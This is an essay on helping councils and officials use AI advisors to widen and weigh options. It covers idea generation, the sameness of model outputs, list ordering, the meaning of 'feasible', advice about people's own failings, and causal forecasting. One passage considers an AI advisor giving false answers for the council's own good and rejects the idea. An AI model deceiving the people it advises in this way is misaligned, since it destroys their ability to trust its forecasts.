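Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to be complete. The evidence suggested that people mainly failed to think of the missing causes, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes added to the problem. If so, supplying the missing items will help more than warning people that the list is incomplete.

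People also miss options in decisions that matter to them personally. The first of five studies in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set wasn't obvious. The ones they missed were, on average, as good as the ones they found. If a person finds four out of ten options, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, she has a 60% chance of having missed the best one.

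The other four studies showed that people produced more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts. This is why the council's procedure starts with aims. An officer might write "fewer cars at half past eight", "cleaner air outside schools" and "deliveries that still reach the shops", and then ask what would serve each aim on its own. The last aim could lead her to night-time deliveries, which she might never have thought of if she had started by asking for "ways to cut traffic".

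Organisations often don't look for a second option. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions at medium and large organisations in the United States and Canada, interviewing the people involved and following each decision for two years. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of cases. (Chip Heath, in *Making great decisions* (2015), gives a different figure from Nutt's research, saying that leaders considered a single alternative in 70% of important decisions.) When managers developed several options, the success rate rose from 56% to 70%.

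In one of Nutt's cases, an air-conditioning company agreed to make a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to build one of its parts, a heat wheel. Its chief executive never looked for another design or another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. After two years, 70% of the decisions by managers who began with an objective were still in use, compared with 56% for managers who began with a ready-made idea.

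These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it to use and kept it, so a harmful policy that lasted would count. He also only observed what managers chose to do, so those with more time or easier problems may have developed more options and succeeded for other reasons.

In a 2010 study, the management researchers Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich found that groups whose members first worked separately and then met produced more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout.

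### What a language model adds

A language model can list fifty traffic measures in a minute, and many of them will be good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Rated by customers' willingness to buy, the AI ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to be in the top 10%, but they were more alike than the human ideas. The researchers also found this loss of variety, ranging from small to very large, in data from three earlier studies.

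Newer models gave more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Several methods brought the variety almost up to the human level:

- pooling ideas from different companies' models
- asking the model to reason step by step
- giving it randomly chosen personas or design constraints
- asking it to solve needs that people had identified

Generating more ideas also helped. The ideas kept covering new areas as their number rose from 100 to 1,000, but some areas that people had explored remained hard for the AI to reach.

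A model can widen the range of options one officer considers while narrowing the range considered across cities. An officer who would have thought of five measures gains from a model that suggests twenty, even if twenty residents would have suggested a more varied set. But if a hundred councils ask the same model, they may all get much the same twenty. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this pattern with short stories in 2024. Readers rated stories written with ideas from AI as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more.

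Step-by-step reasoning is probably the easiest improvement for an officer to make. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), it increased the number of categories in a pool of 830 ideas from 23 to 27, and the number of distinct combinations from 85 to 152. One drawback of personas was that a model that kept to a single persona got stuck more easily and explored less over its ten ideas. An officer who uses personas should start a new conversation for each one, such as a bus driver, a shopkeeper and a wheelchair user.

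People often choose options that someone else adds. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 307 moral dilemmas that each offered two choices. They added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the problem, and five people judged each dilemma. People picked one of the additions 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. Picking at random would give 50%, so the results suggest that people took the additions seriously, but not that they strongly preferred them. Compromises were more popular than options that changed the problem, which is another reason to look for moderate versions of the listed options.

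The 15 language models in the same study picked the human-written additions 41% of the time and the ones GPT-5 wrote 82% of the time. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a council shouldn't let an AI system trim a list that mixes people's options with AI-written ones.

### One model or several

A second model may not give a council the options that the first one missed, because different models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced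 an identical motto for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7, even if they contain quite different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, a level that looks extreme when compared with the typical score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

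Neither paper establishes how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they had paid people to write.

When 15 models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest contained many other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the 37 comparisons in the whole collection, 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. So an officer should ask for thirty measures rather than the best one.

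She should also ask more than once. If a measure turns up in 3% of the model's answers, there is a 26% chance that at least one of ten answers will include it, and a 95% chance with a hundred. This assumes the answers are independent, so she needs to start a new conversation each time.

Asking the model to be original seems to help less. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

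Using another company's model as the second source in the council's procedure is better than having no second source, as Terwiesch and colleagues found when they pooled ideas, but the two models aren't independent. If both leave out a rush-hour charge, that is little evidence about whether the charge would be worth considering. A person with different interests or knowledge, such as a bus driver, a market trader or an opposition councillor, would be a better second source. Records of what other cities have tried would also work. Anyone consulted should write their own list before seeing the existing one, because otherwise they may miss the same options.

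### How presentation shortens a complete list

Even if all forty measures are on the page, readers may give serious thought to only a few, and the order of the list can influence which ones. In the 1992 elections in Ohio, where officials rotated the order of names between voting districts, the political scientists Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Councillors know more about traffic measures than many voters know about minor candidates, so the effect on them may be smaller. Giving each councillor the list in a different order is easy and stops the same measure from getting the advantage every time.

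*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models, too, chose less well as lists grew longer, and that they favoured options near the top. Dividing the list into groups and repeating the comparison in different orders made the choices much more reliable. An officer who wants forecasts for forty measures could likewise submit them in small, shuffled batches.

How a list divides its options also affects how important they look. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that people gave a cause more weight when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail made little difference. An advisor that lists four kinds of bus lane and one congestion charge may therefore make buses seem like most of the answer. Each family of measures should have one line, with its variants underneath.

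A label like "unrealistic" could mean 2% or 20%, and it doesn't show what would raise the figure. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the way AI systems rank paths and format options makes some futures look reachable and others less visible, and that this can happen even when people have plenty of options. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. The advisor should replace the label with a probability and the main obstacle.

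Cut-offs do the most damage when the software applies them. If the advisor's screen hides every option with a forecast below 20%, a congestion charge at 19% disappears while higher parking fees at 21% stay, although no forecaster can reliably tell 19% from 21%. The screen should show every option at first and let readers hide some.

### Judging before seeing the forecast

Before the officer opens the forecasts, each committee member should first rate how much they would want each option if the city could have it, then write down their own estimate of its chances. This order matters because thinking about feasibility can lower support for an option, as it did for Elizabeth Warren.

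Researchers have tested a similar delay with AI advice, mostly for predictions and diagnoses. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own decision before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so an officer who delays forecasts will probably get complaints.

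Delaying an AI's advice can also make people ignore it when it is good. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Ma, Zheng and colleagues reach a similar view in their review of earlier work in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024). They report that forcing people to think first reduced their reliance on AI but risked reducing it too much.

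So people who make their own judgement first give the advice less weight, but they don't necessarily get better at telling good advice from bad. That is still reasonable for an option with a low forecast, because people find out when they were wrong to try something but seldom when they were wrong to reject it. The argument is weaker when a failed attempt would be very expensive or impossible to reverse.

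Ma and colleagues tried to keep the benefit without leading people to neglect good advice. In their system, a person and an AI each rate how much every consideration matters, discuss where they differ, and can revise their views. They tested it on predictions of whether applicants would get into graduate school, using cases that people and the AI got right only about half the time. People using the system made better decisions, and judged better when to rely on the AI, than people using an assistant that simply explained its suggestion. For the congestion charge, a councillor could compare her list of obstacles with the advisor's before either gives a forecast.

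### Keeping dropped options in view

After the forecasts arrive, the officer still has to choose three items for the agenda. Every other item goes on a public list, with the reason it was left off the agenda and the condition that would reopen it.

| Dropped option | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 10% forecast, because shopkeepers oppose it | The traders' association agrees to discuss exemptions, or a neighbouring city adopts a charge |
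| Car-free weekday | The police can't staff the road closures | The police approve closures that volunteers can run |
| Tram line | It costs more than the council may borrow | The government opens a fund for city transport |

A useful condition names an event that anyone can check. "If public opinion improves" fails this test, because the officer can always say it hasn't improved enough. The list also needs an owner and a date for the next review, so that somebody checks the conditions. Any two councillors keep the right to restore an option with a low forecast, even if its condition hasn't been met.

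The evidence for this step is indirect. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people give too little weight to what they can't see, which is a reason to keep dropped options visible. The condition for reopening deals with rejections that go out of date, as the hospital's rule on ECMO could. But a page with two hundred dropped options would probably go unread. The officer can shorten the list by merging near-duplicates, as long as she keeps the variants under the merged heading.

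### When a shorter list is better

One objection to listing options first is that people faced with forty of them will give up or choose badly. The best-known evidence is a test that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 2000. A stall in a Californian grocery shop offered either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display.

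Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied widely, and more choice did harm in some experiments and good in others. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and concluded that a large selection does more harm when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they have to choose rather than just browse.

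All four conditions could easily apply to a transport committee with one evening. Bus lanes and a congestion charge differ in cost, timing and who pays, and some councillors won't have made up their minds. The average of zero therefore offers little reassurance, and the committee is right to want a short agenda. It can still consider many options beforehand if the officer and the advisor work through 40 measures over a fortnight. The committee can then debate three of them and keep the other 37 on the public list.

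The search for options also has to stop at some point. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that it can be rational to choose from an AI system's list without knowing whether the best option is on it, if further searching would cost more than it is likely to gain. Suppose another day of searching costs £500 in staff time, and a better option would be worth £50,000 more to the city than the best one so far. The extra day is worthwhile if the chance of finding such an option that day is above 1%.

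Villiger points out that people usually don't know these figures. He also assumes an AI system without biases. If the advisor keeps missing the same kind of option, the officer can spend another day asking it and find nothing new, and she may conclude that she has found everything. Before she stops, she should ask at least one other source. If a bus driver, for example, adds three good measures in ten minutes, she was about to stop too early.

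It is better to start with a short list when a decision is urgent, or when it is small and easy to reverse. When a water main bursts under the high street, the engineer needs two or three workable diversions at once, and a slightly better fourth isn't worth the delay. When the council is choosing where to put a temporary bus stop, it can try one place and move the stop the following week. A congestion charge, by contrast, takes years to set up, and if it drops off the agenda it may not come back to the committee for a decade, so it is worth spending a fortnight on the list.

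## Separating what can be done from what will be chosen

Suppose the eleven councillors on the transport committee have the final say on a congestion charge. They ask the advisor how likely the city is to have one running by 2030, and it answers "7%". It got that figure by multiplying three others:

- a 10% chance that the committee adopts the charge
- an 80% chance that nobody else then stops it, for example a minister who refuses permission or traders who win a court case
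- a 90% chance that an old bridge is strong enough for the diverted traffic

If the committee adopts the charge, it has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of running by 2030. The 10% chance of adoption is a prediction about the eleven people reading the answer, and they can make it 100% by casting six votes. If they take the overall 7% as a measure of how hard a charge would be to set up, they will drop it and record in the minutes that it wasn't feasible, presenting their own choice as a fact about the city.

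Southwood's *The feasibility issue* describes this mistake and two similar ones. People call something infeasible because they think it is unlikely, because they think it is wrong, or because a more convenient version of it is infeasible. As an example of the third, someone may call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they only have grounds to say that we can't have one without higher petrol prices. In the council's case, an officer might say "we can't have a charge" when they mean that the city can't have one that every shopkeeper likes. Southwood warns that these mistakes matter because people use feasibility to set the agenda. Once they judge a proposal infeasible, they don't consider whether to pursue it.

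### What "feasible" means

Philosophers disagree about what makes an option feasible. A useful test case is an option that fails only because nobody is motivated to try it. Suppose all eleven councillors could vote for the charge, and it would probably work if they did, but none of them wants to propose it.

On the simplest account, an option is feasible if it is likely to happen, which would make the charge infeasible. Southwood rejects this account because it gives absurd results in other cases. Australia could easily invade Tuvalu, a Pacific nation of about 10,000 people, but on this account an invasion is infeasible because it almost certainly won't happen.

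Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, proposed that an option is feasible if the people concerned would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. The charge passes this test. In Southwood's example, the Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia but is strongly disposed not to try, whereas it couldn't stop all recreational drug use however hard it tried.

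Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, divide the obstacles into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, rule an option out. Soft constraints, such as a weak economy or a hostile local culture, only make success less likely, and they can change. An option that breaks no hard constraint is more or less feasible depending on how likely people are to succeed if they try. The charge also rates well on this account, which shows the council what it might work on. If the bridge can't carry the traffic, persuasion won't help, but the shopkeepers may change their minds if the council offers them exemptions.

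Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also suggest that if one option is more feasible than another, that is some reason to choose it. Southwood doubts this. If a dictatorship would find one of two atrocities slightly easier to carry out, that gives it no reason to commit that one. Likewise, a 60% forecast for bus lanes counts in their favour only if bus lanes are worth having.

Some philosophers count an option as feasible only if people can achieve it without undue sacrifice. On this view, whether the charge is feasible depends on how bad it would be for a few councillors to lose their seats. Southwood objects that whether something can be done and how much sacrifice it would require are different questions. An option that requires great sacrifice may still deserve debate if the alternatives are worse.

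Southwood has also criticised the account he proposed with Brennan. In an imagined case, the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he can't even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible on that account. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, though others are willing to accept it. The example shows that "nobody is motivated" can mean that people don't want to try or that they are unable to.

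Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* starts from what people use the word "feasible" for. He argues that its function is to pick out the actions that people can fittingly deliberate about, and that none of the main existing accounts of feasibility does this. On this view, the councillors' reluctance alone is a poor reason to call the charge infeasible, since a debate could change what they want.

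| Account of "feasible" | Councillors don't want to try | Councillors are unable to try |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Likely to succeed if tried | Feasible | Feasible |
| Breaks no hard constraint, and likely to succeed if tried | Feasible | Feasible, unless the inability is itself a hard constraint |
| Achievable without undue cost | Depends on the cost | Depends on the cost |
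| Fit to deliberate about | Feasible | Infeasible |

The second column matters most in practice, because councillors are seldom in Phelps's position. A councillor who fears losing her seat can still vote for an option, so the advisor should report that risk as a drawback. A merely unpopular option is infeasible only under the first account, which an advisor applies when it labels an option with a 10% chance of adoption "unrealistic".

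Philosophers haven't settled the question. In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, Carey (2025) argues that feasibility judgments serve several useful purposes and shouldn't be reduced to one. An advisor doesn't have to decide who is right, but it does have to make clear which question it is answering when it gives a figure.

It is also unclear what it means for a committee of eleven to "try". Southwood points out that even if each member of a group can do her part, the members may not be able to work together. Six councillors may be willing to vote for the charge, but each may wait for the others to declare first. If so, the advisor should name that obstacle, because an informal show of hands might remove it.

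### Whether advice should allow for people's failings

Suppose the committee can adopt the charge but the advisor is confident that it won't. Ethicists have long disputed whether advice should take this into account, usually starting from a case that Holly Smith published in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk.

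| What the professor does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the comments | Gets a first-rate job |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else, and a second-rate job |
| Accepts and never writes them | Gets no job |

He is able to write the comments, but he won't if he accepts. Actualists such as Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter judge each choice by what would actually follow from it, so they think he should decline. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

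The council could face the same choice over a design study. Suppose the study costs £200,000 and adopting the charge afterwards would bring the city benefits worth £5 million. The committee could do both, but would in fact lose interest after commissioning the study. An advisor that followed actualism would recommend against the study, because the committee would drop the charge and waste the £200,000. An advisor that followed possibilism would recommend commissioning the study and adopting the charge, because the committee can do both.

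The main objection to possibilism is that following only part of its advice can bring about the worst result. If the professor accepts, as possibilism requires, but doesn't write the comments, the student ends up with no job. Possibilism would require him to accept even if the student stood to lose far more. Possibilists answer that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he won't write the comments.

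Possibilists also have to explain what someone should tell a friend he knows well. Fred Feldman, one of them, thought that the best advice may be false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. This may be sound for a child, but it would be a bad policy for an AI advisor. A council that knew its advisor gave false answers for the council's own good couldn't take any of its forecasts at face value.

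One objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own faults. Under actualism, the professor's unreliability is the only reason he has no duty to help the student. More extreme is the case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody, but under actualism he should kill the one. Similarly, the more studies a council has wasted, the more strongly an actualist would advise it never to start another.

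Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism partly avoids this. They say the professor ought to accept and write the comments, if those are considered as one option, but ought to decline if the question is only whether to accept. He can't follow both instructions, but if he followed the first, the second would no longer apply.

The two sides can agree on what the professor could do and what he would do, so an advisor can report both without taking a side: "You could commission the study and adopt the charge. You have commissioned six such studies since 2015 and adopted none of the schemes." The councillors can then decide whether to plan around their record or act differently this time.

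The philosophers also simplify the problem by assuming that everyone knows what the professor would do, whereas an advisor has only a probability. If the chance that the committee follows through is q, the study's expected gain in millions of pounds is 5q − 0.2, which is positive whenever q is above 4%. If q is 10%, the study gains the city £300,000 on average. So even a councillor who agrees with the actualists should vote for the study, although the committee will probably drop the charge.

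A third group, the securitists, holds that a prediction of later failure should count only if the person can't do something now to prevent it. If the professor could ensure that he writes the comments by forming a firm intention today, he should accept. This may be the most useful view for a council, because it prompts the advisor to look for ways the committee could bind itself. For example, the committee could approve the study and the charge in a single vote, with the charge starting automatically unless a later majority repeals it.

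Who is asking also matters. Southwood contrasts a journal editor, who may reasonably decide not to send Procrastinate a paper because he won't finish the review in time, with Procrastinate himself, who would sound odd if he declined on the same grounds. A national campaign group choosing which cities to spend its money on is like the editor, and it has good reason to use the 10% forecast. The committee is like Procrastinate, and it would sound odd if it gave the forecast as its reason for not acting.

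### Whether people can forecast their own choices

Some philosophers go further and argue that people deciding what to do shouldn't assign probabilities to their own choices at all. This is the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn argued for it in 1977, and Isaac Levi developed it in later work.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supports it with an argument about betting. Suppose a councillor prefers voting for the charge to voting against it, and somebody offers her a bet that pays £10 if she votes for it. The argument runs as follows:

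1. At a price of £9.99, she can buy the bet, vote for the charge as she wanted to, and gain a penny. The same reasoning works at any price below £10, so her fair price is £10.
2. If a fair price measures probability, she must be certain that she will vote for the charge.
3. If she is certain, she no longer regards voting against it as a real possibility.
4. The options open to her are then just the ones she judges best, so rules for choosing well have nothing left to rule out.

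Levi concludes that she shouldn't assign her own options the kind of probability that could set a fair price for a bet. Spohn's version starts from her control over the outcome. She would change her vote to win the bet if the gain were large enough, so her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain. We therefore can't infer how likely she thought the vote was from the odds she accepts.

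Levi's claim is narrower than the slogan. He accepts that the councillor can predict her own behaviour when she isn't deliberating about it. He even allows that she could have a probability for her vote while she deliberates, but calls it "a useless epiphenomenon", meaning it doesn't help her decide.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that probabilities aren't betting prices. The two differ whenever a bet affects the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice likewise affects that choice, so the price someone would pay for the bet doesn't measure how likely she thought the choice was beforehand.

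Hájek also thinks people do assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. A diner who hasn't yet ordered can judge that she is more likely to choose red wine than a shot of petrol. If someone is torn between two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, she becomes more likely to accept that offer, even though she is still deliberating. People have evidence about themselves from their past choices, and they can notice slight inclinations that nobody else can see. A rational person can also be uncertain whether she will choose rationally, although Levi's argument assumes otherwise. Hájek adds that the claim that deliberators lack such probabilities seems especially implausible for groups, which would include a committee.

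Hájek's reply to the betting argument is convincing. A councillor can think "I'll probably vote for the bus lanes again" while she is still making up her mind. But it doesn't follow that this thought should affect her vote. Hájek points to theories of choice that give such probabilities a role. In one, by Brian Skyrms, a person deliberates by repeatedly revising them as she works out which option is better. Even there, a choice becomes more probable because it looks better, so an outside forecast that the councillor will vote against the charge doesn't make the charge worse.

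Huw Price has suggested a compromise in which people have probabilities for their own choices but don't use them to decide. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the dispute as being about whether it is rational to take predictions of one's own behaviour into account. That question matters more for an advisor, and the answer seems to depend on timing. A forecast of how the councillor will vote tonight gives her nothing to weigh, since she is about to decide that herself. But it is useful for her to hear that she and her colleagues will lose interest in two years, because she can't cast those later votes tonight, though she can make the charge harder to abandon.

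### People who believe an AI has predicted them

There is some experimental evidence that people change their choices because an AI has supposedly predicted them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using an adapted version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1969.

Each participant saw two boxes, A and B, and could take both or only box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't learn the prediction before choosing, and nothing they did could change what was in the box.

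| The AI's prediction | Payment for taking only box B | Payment for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes therefore pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. Yet in the first study, which had 200 participants, 41% of the AI group gave up the guaranteed dollar and took only box B. In a comparison group, where a random wheel decided what went into the box, 26% did so (p = 0.025).

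In the second study, which had 601 people, 15.3% took only box B with a random generator. With an AI, 45.0% did, or 42.0% among people who first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their attitudes to risk and luck. The conversation made no significant difference, so the word "AI" seems to have been enough to produce the effect. Across the two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Giving up the dollar reduced earnings in the AI groups by 10.7% if the AI always predicted one box, when taking both boxes pays $4, and by 42.9% if it always predicted two, when taking both pays $1.

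The third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations, with no money at stake. In one, a company has interviewed the participant and made its final decision, based on a prediction of whether the participant would interview elsewhere. The participant must then accept or decline an interview with another company. Declining can't affect the decision, just as leaving box A can't put money in box B. Across the three situations, people made the choice equivalent to taking only box B in 10.6% of cases when nobody had predicted their behaviour, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The difference between the last two figures was statistically significant (p = 0.032). A council that replaced its AI advisor with a human consultant would therefore have no reason to expect the effect to disappear.

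In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and the share who did so stayed about the same. For the other half, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this group taking only box B kept falling, but was still 30.6% in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% who had taken only box B with a random generator, and conclude that the AI's influence can survive repeated wrong predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the people with the random generator played only once.

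Over the five rounds, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for the change in behaviour may be that people who kept finding box B empty learned to take the dollar. In either case, an auditor who looked only at the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people.

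People who gave up the dollar may not have made a mistake, and Naito and Shirado don't claim they were irrational. Some philosophers defend taking only box B because a person's choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who take only box B get $2.70 on average (0.9 × 3) and people who take both get $1.30 (1 + 0.1 × 3). Other philosophers reply that box B is already full or empty, so the choice can't affect it.

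Even on the first view, taking box B alone pays more only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that rate, box B alone pays $1.86 on average and both boxes pay $2.14. People who took only box B gave similar estimates to everyone else, so this defence probably doesn't apply to all of them.

Some participants may have misunderstood the game. A few wrote that they had expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they took only box B instead. If they were right about the prediction, box B was empty and they got nothing. But everyone had passed a comprehension test, and people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only box B, so ignorance of AI doesn't explain the result.

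The experiments are also quite different from a councillor's situation when she reads "10%". Participants chose without seeing the prediction, whereas she sees it before she votes. Their money depended on what the AI had predicted, but she gains nothing from matching a forecast. No real AI made any predictions, so the experiments measured the effect of people's beliefs about AI, and the results might differ for a system with a proven record. Naito and Shirado's work is good evidence that people can reason from a prediction of their own behaviour, but it doesn't show that a low forecast would make a councillor less likely to vote for the charge.

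### How to word the forecast

An advisor can avoid most of this confusion if it reports separately what the decider controls, what other people control and what nobody controls. For the congestion charge, the committee would read:

| Who controls it | What the advisor reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The committee | What it would have to do and what that would cost, with no probability | "You can adopt the charge with six votes. Setting it up would cost £4 million, and some of you might lose your seats." |
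| Other people | The chance that they let it go ahead, and what might change their minds | "If you adopt it, there is an 80% chance that nobody else stops it. The main risk is a court case by traders, which exemptions might prevent." |
| Nobody | The chance that the facts allow it, and how to find out | "There is a 90% chance that the bridge is strong enough. A £30,000 survey would settle this." |

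The headline figure is then "72% if you adopt it" instead of "7%". The advisor has to estimate that figure carefully, because cities that adopt a charge may differ from other cities in ways that affect whether the charge works.

The division depends on who is reading. For a single councillor, the other ten votes belong in the second row. The officer who draws up the agenda doesn't control any votes, so an advisor writing for her could correctly report a 10% chance of adoption as other people's behaviour. But she is choosing on the committee's behalf, and if she drops the charge because of that figure, the committee's own choice is again treated as a fact about the city. The advisor should therefore write for the people who make the final decision, even when someone else asks the question.

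The committee may still want to know how it is likely to vote, for example before it pays for the design study. The advisor can give that forecast on a separate line, along with its evidence and any way the committee could commit itself: "Your past votes suggest a 10% chance that you will adopt the charge. You could approve the study and the charge together." It should use "infeasible" only for obstacles that would remain even if everyone wanted the charge, such as a bridge that can't carry the traffic. If the obstacle is that councillors don't want the charge, the advisor should say so.

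## Asking what would happen if an option were tried

The advisor can arrive at a figure like "72% if you adopt it" in two ways. It can look at how often a charge works in cities that adopt one, or it can estimate what would happen if this city adopted one. The two answers can differ enough to change whether the option stays on the shortlist.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to shortlist a scheme for next year that would pay firms to take on apprentices. A recession and normal times are equally likely. Ministers like such schemes when jobs are scarce, so the chance of adoption is 80% in a recession and 20% otherwise. But firms hire less in a recession, so the scheme's chance of success if adopted is 30% in a recession and 70% otherwise. Officials drop any option whose forecast chance of success is below 40%.

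| Question | Calculation | Answer | Does the scheme stay on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the ministry adopts the scheme and it succeeds? | (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7) | 19% | No |
| If we hear that the ministry has adopted the scheme, how likely is it to succeed? (conditional forecast) | 0.19 ÷ 0.5 | 38% | No |
| If the ministry adopted the scheme whatever the state of the economy, how likely would it be to succeed? (causal forecast) | (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.7) | 50% | Yes |

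All three answers are correct. A college deciding today whether to hire trainers needs the 19%. A bank that hears next year that the ministry has adopted the scheme, and knows nothing else, needs the 38%. The officials need the 50%, because they are deciding whether the scheme is worth having available. If they used the 19%, they would be counting the ministry's own reluctance against the scheme, and with the 38% they would be counting the recessions in which ministers tend to turn to it.

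By next year the minister will know whether there is a recession, so she should replace the 50% forecast with 30% if there is one or 70% if there isn't. If the scheme is still on the list, she can adopt it only in normal times, when it has a 70% chance of success. Officials who used the conditional forecast would have taken the scheme off the list a year earlier, leaving her without that option.

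### Averaging over the common causes

The second and third answers differ because the economy affects both adoption and success. Out of 100 such ministries, 50 would adopt the scheme, 40 of them during a recession. Learning that a ministry adopted the scheme therefore raises the probability of a recession from 50% to 80%, so the conditional forecast gives the 30% success rate four times as much weight as the 70% rate. The causal forecast weights them equally because adopting the scheme doesn't cause a recession.

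An advisor can get from one to the other in this way:

1. List everything that affects both whether the option is chosen and whether it succeeds.
2. Forecast the chance of success, if the option is chosen, for each combination of those factors.
3. Average the forecasts, weighting each combination by how likely it is before anyone chooses.

Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 possible combinations. Alexander points out that nobody could reasonably ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them at a somewhat higher cost. At least one company tries something similar, although there are no studies of how well it works. The forecasting experts he spoke to were less enthusiastic about simply asking a model the causal question.

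Adding factors doesn't always improve the estimate. The number of firms that sign up for the scheme also predicts its success, but that number is partly a result of the scheme. An advisor that compared only cases with the same number of firms would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure. The list should include only factors that were already settled when the ministry chose.

### When nobody recorded the common cause

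The calculation is impossible if the common cause is missing from the data. Suppose a statistician has records from 100 countries. Fifty adopted an apprenticeship scheme and 19 of those schemes succeeded, but nobody recorded the state of the economy. She can calculate the 38% success rate, but she cannot tell from her data that the causal answer is 50%.

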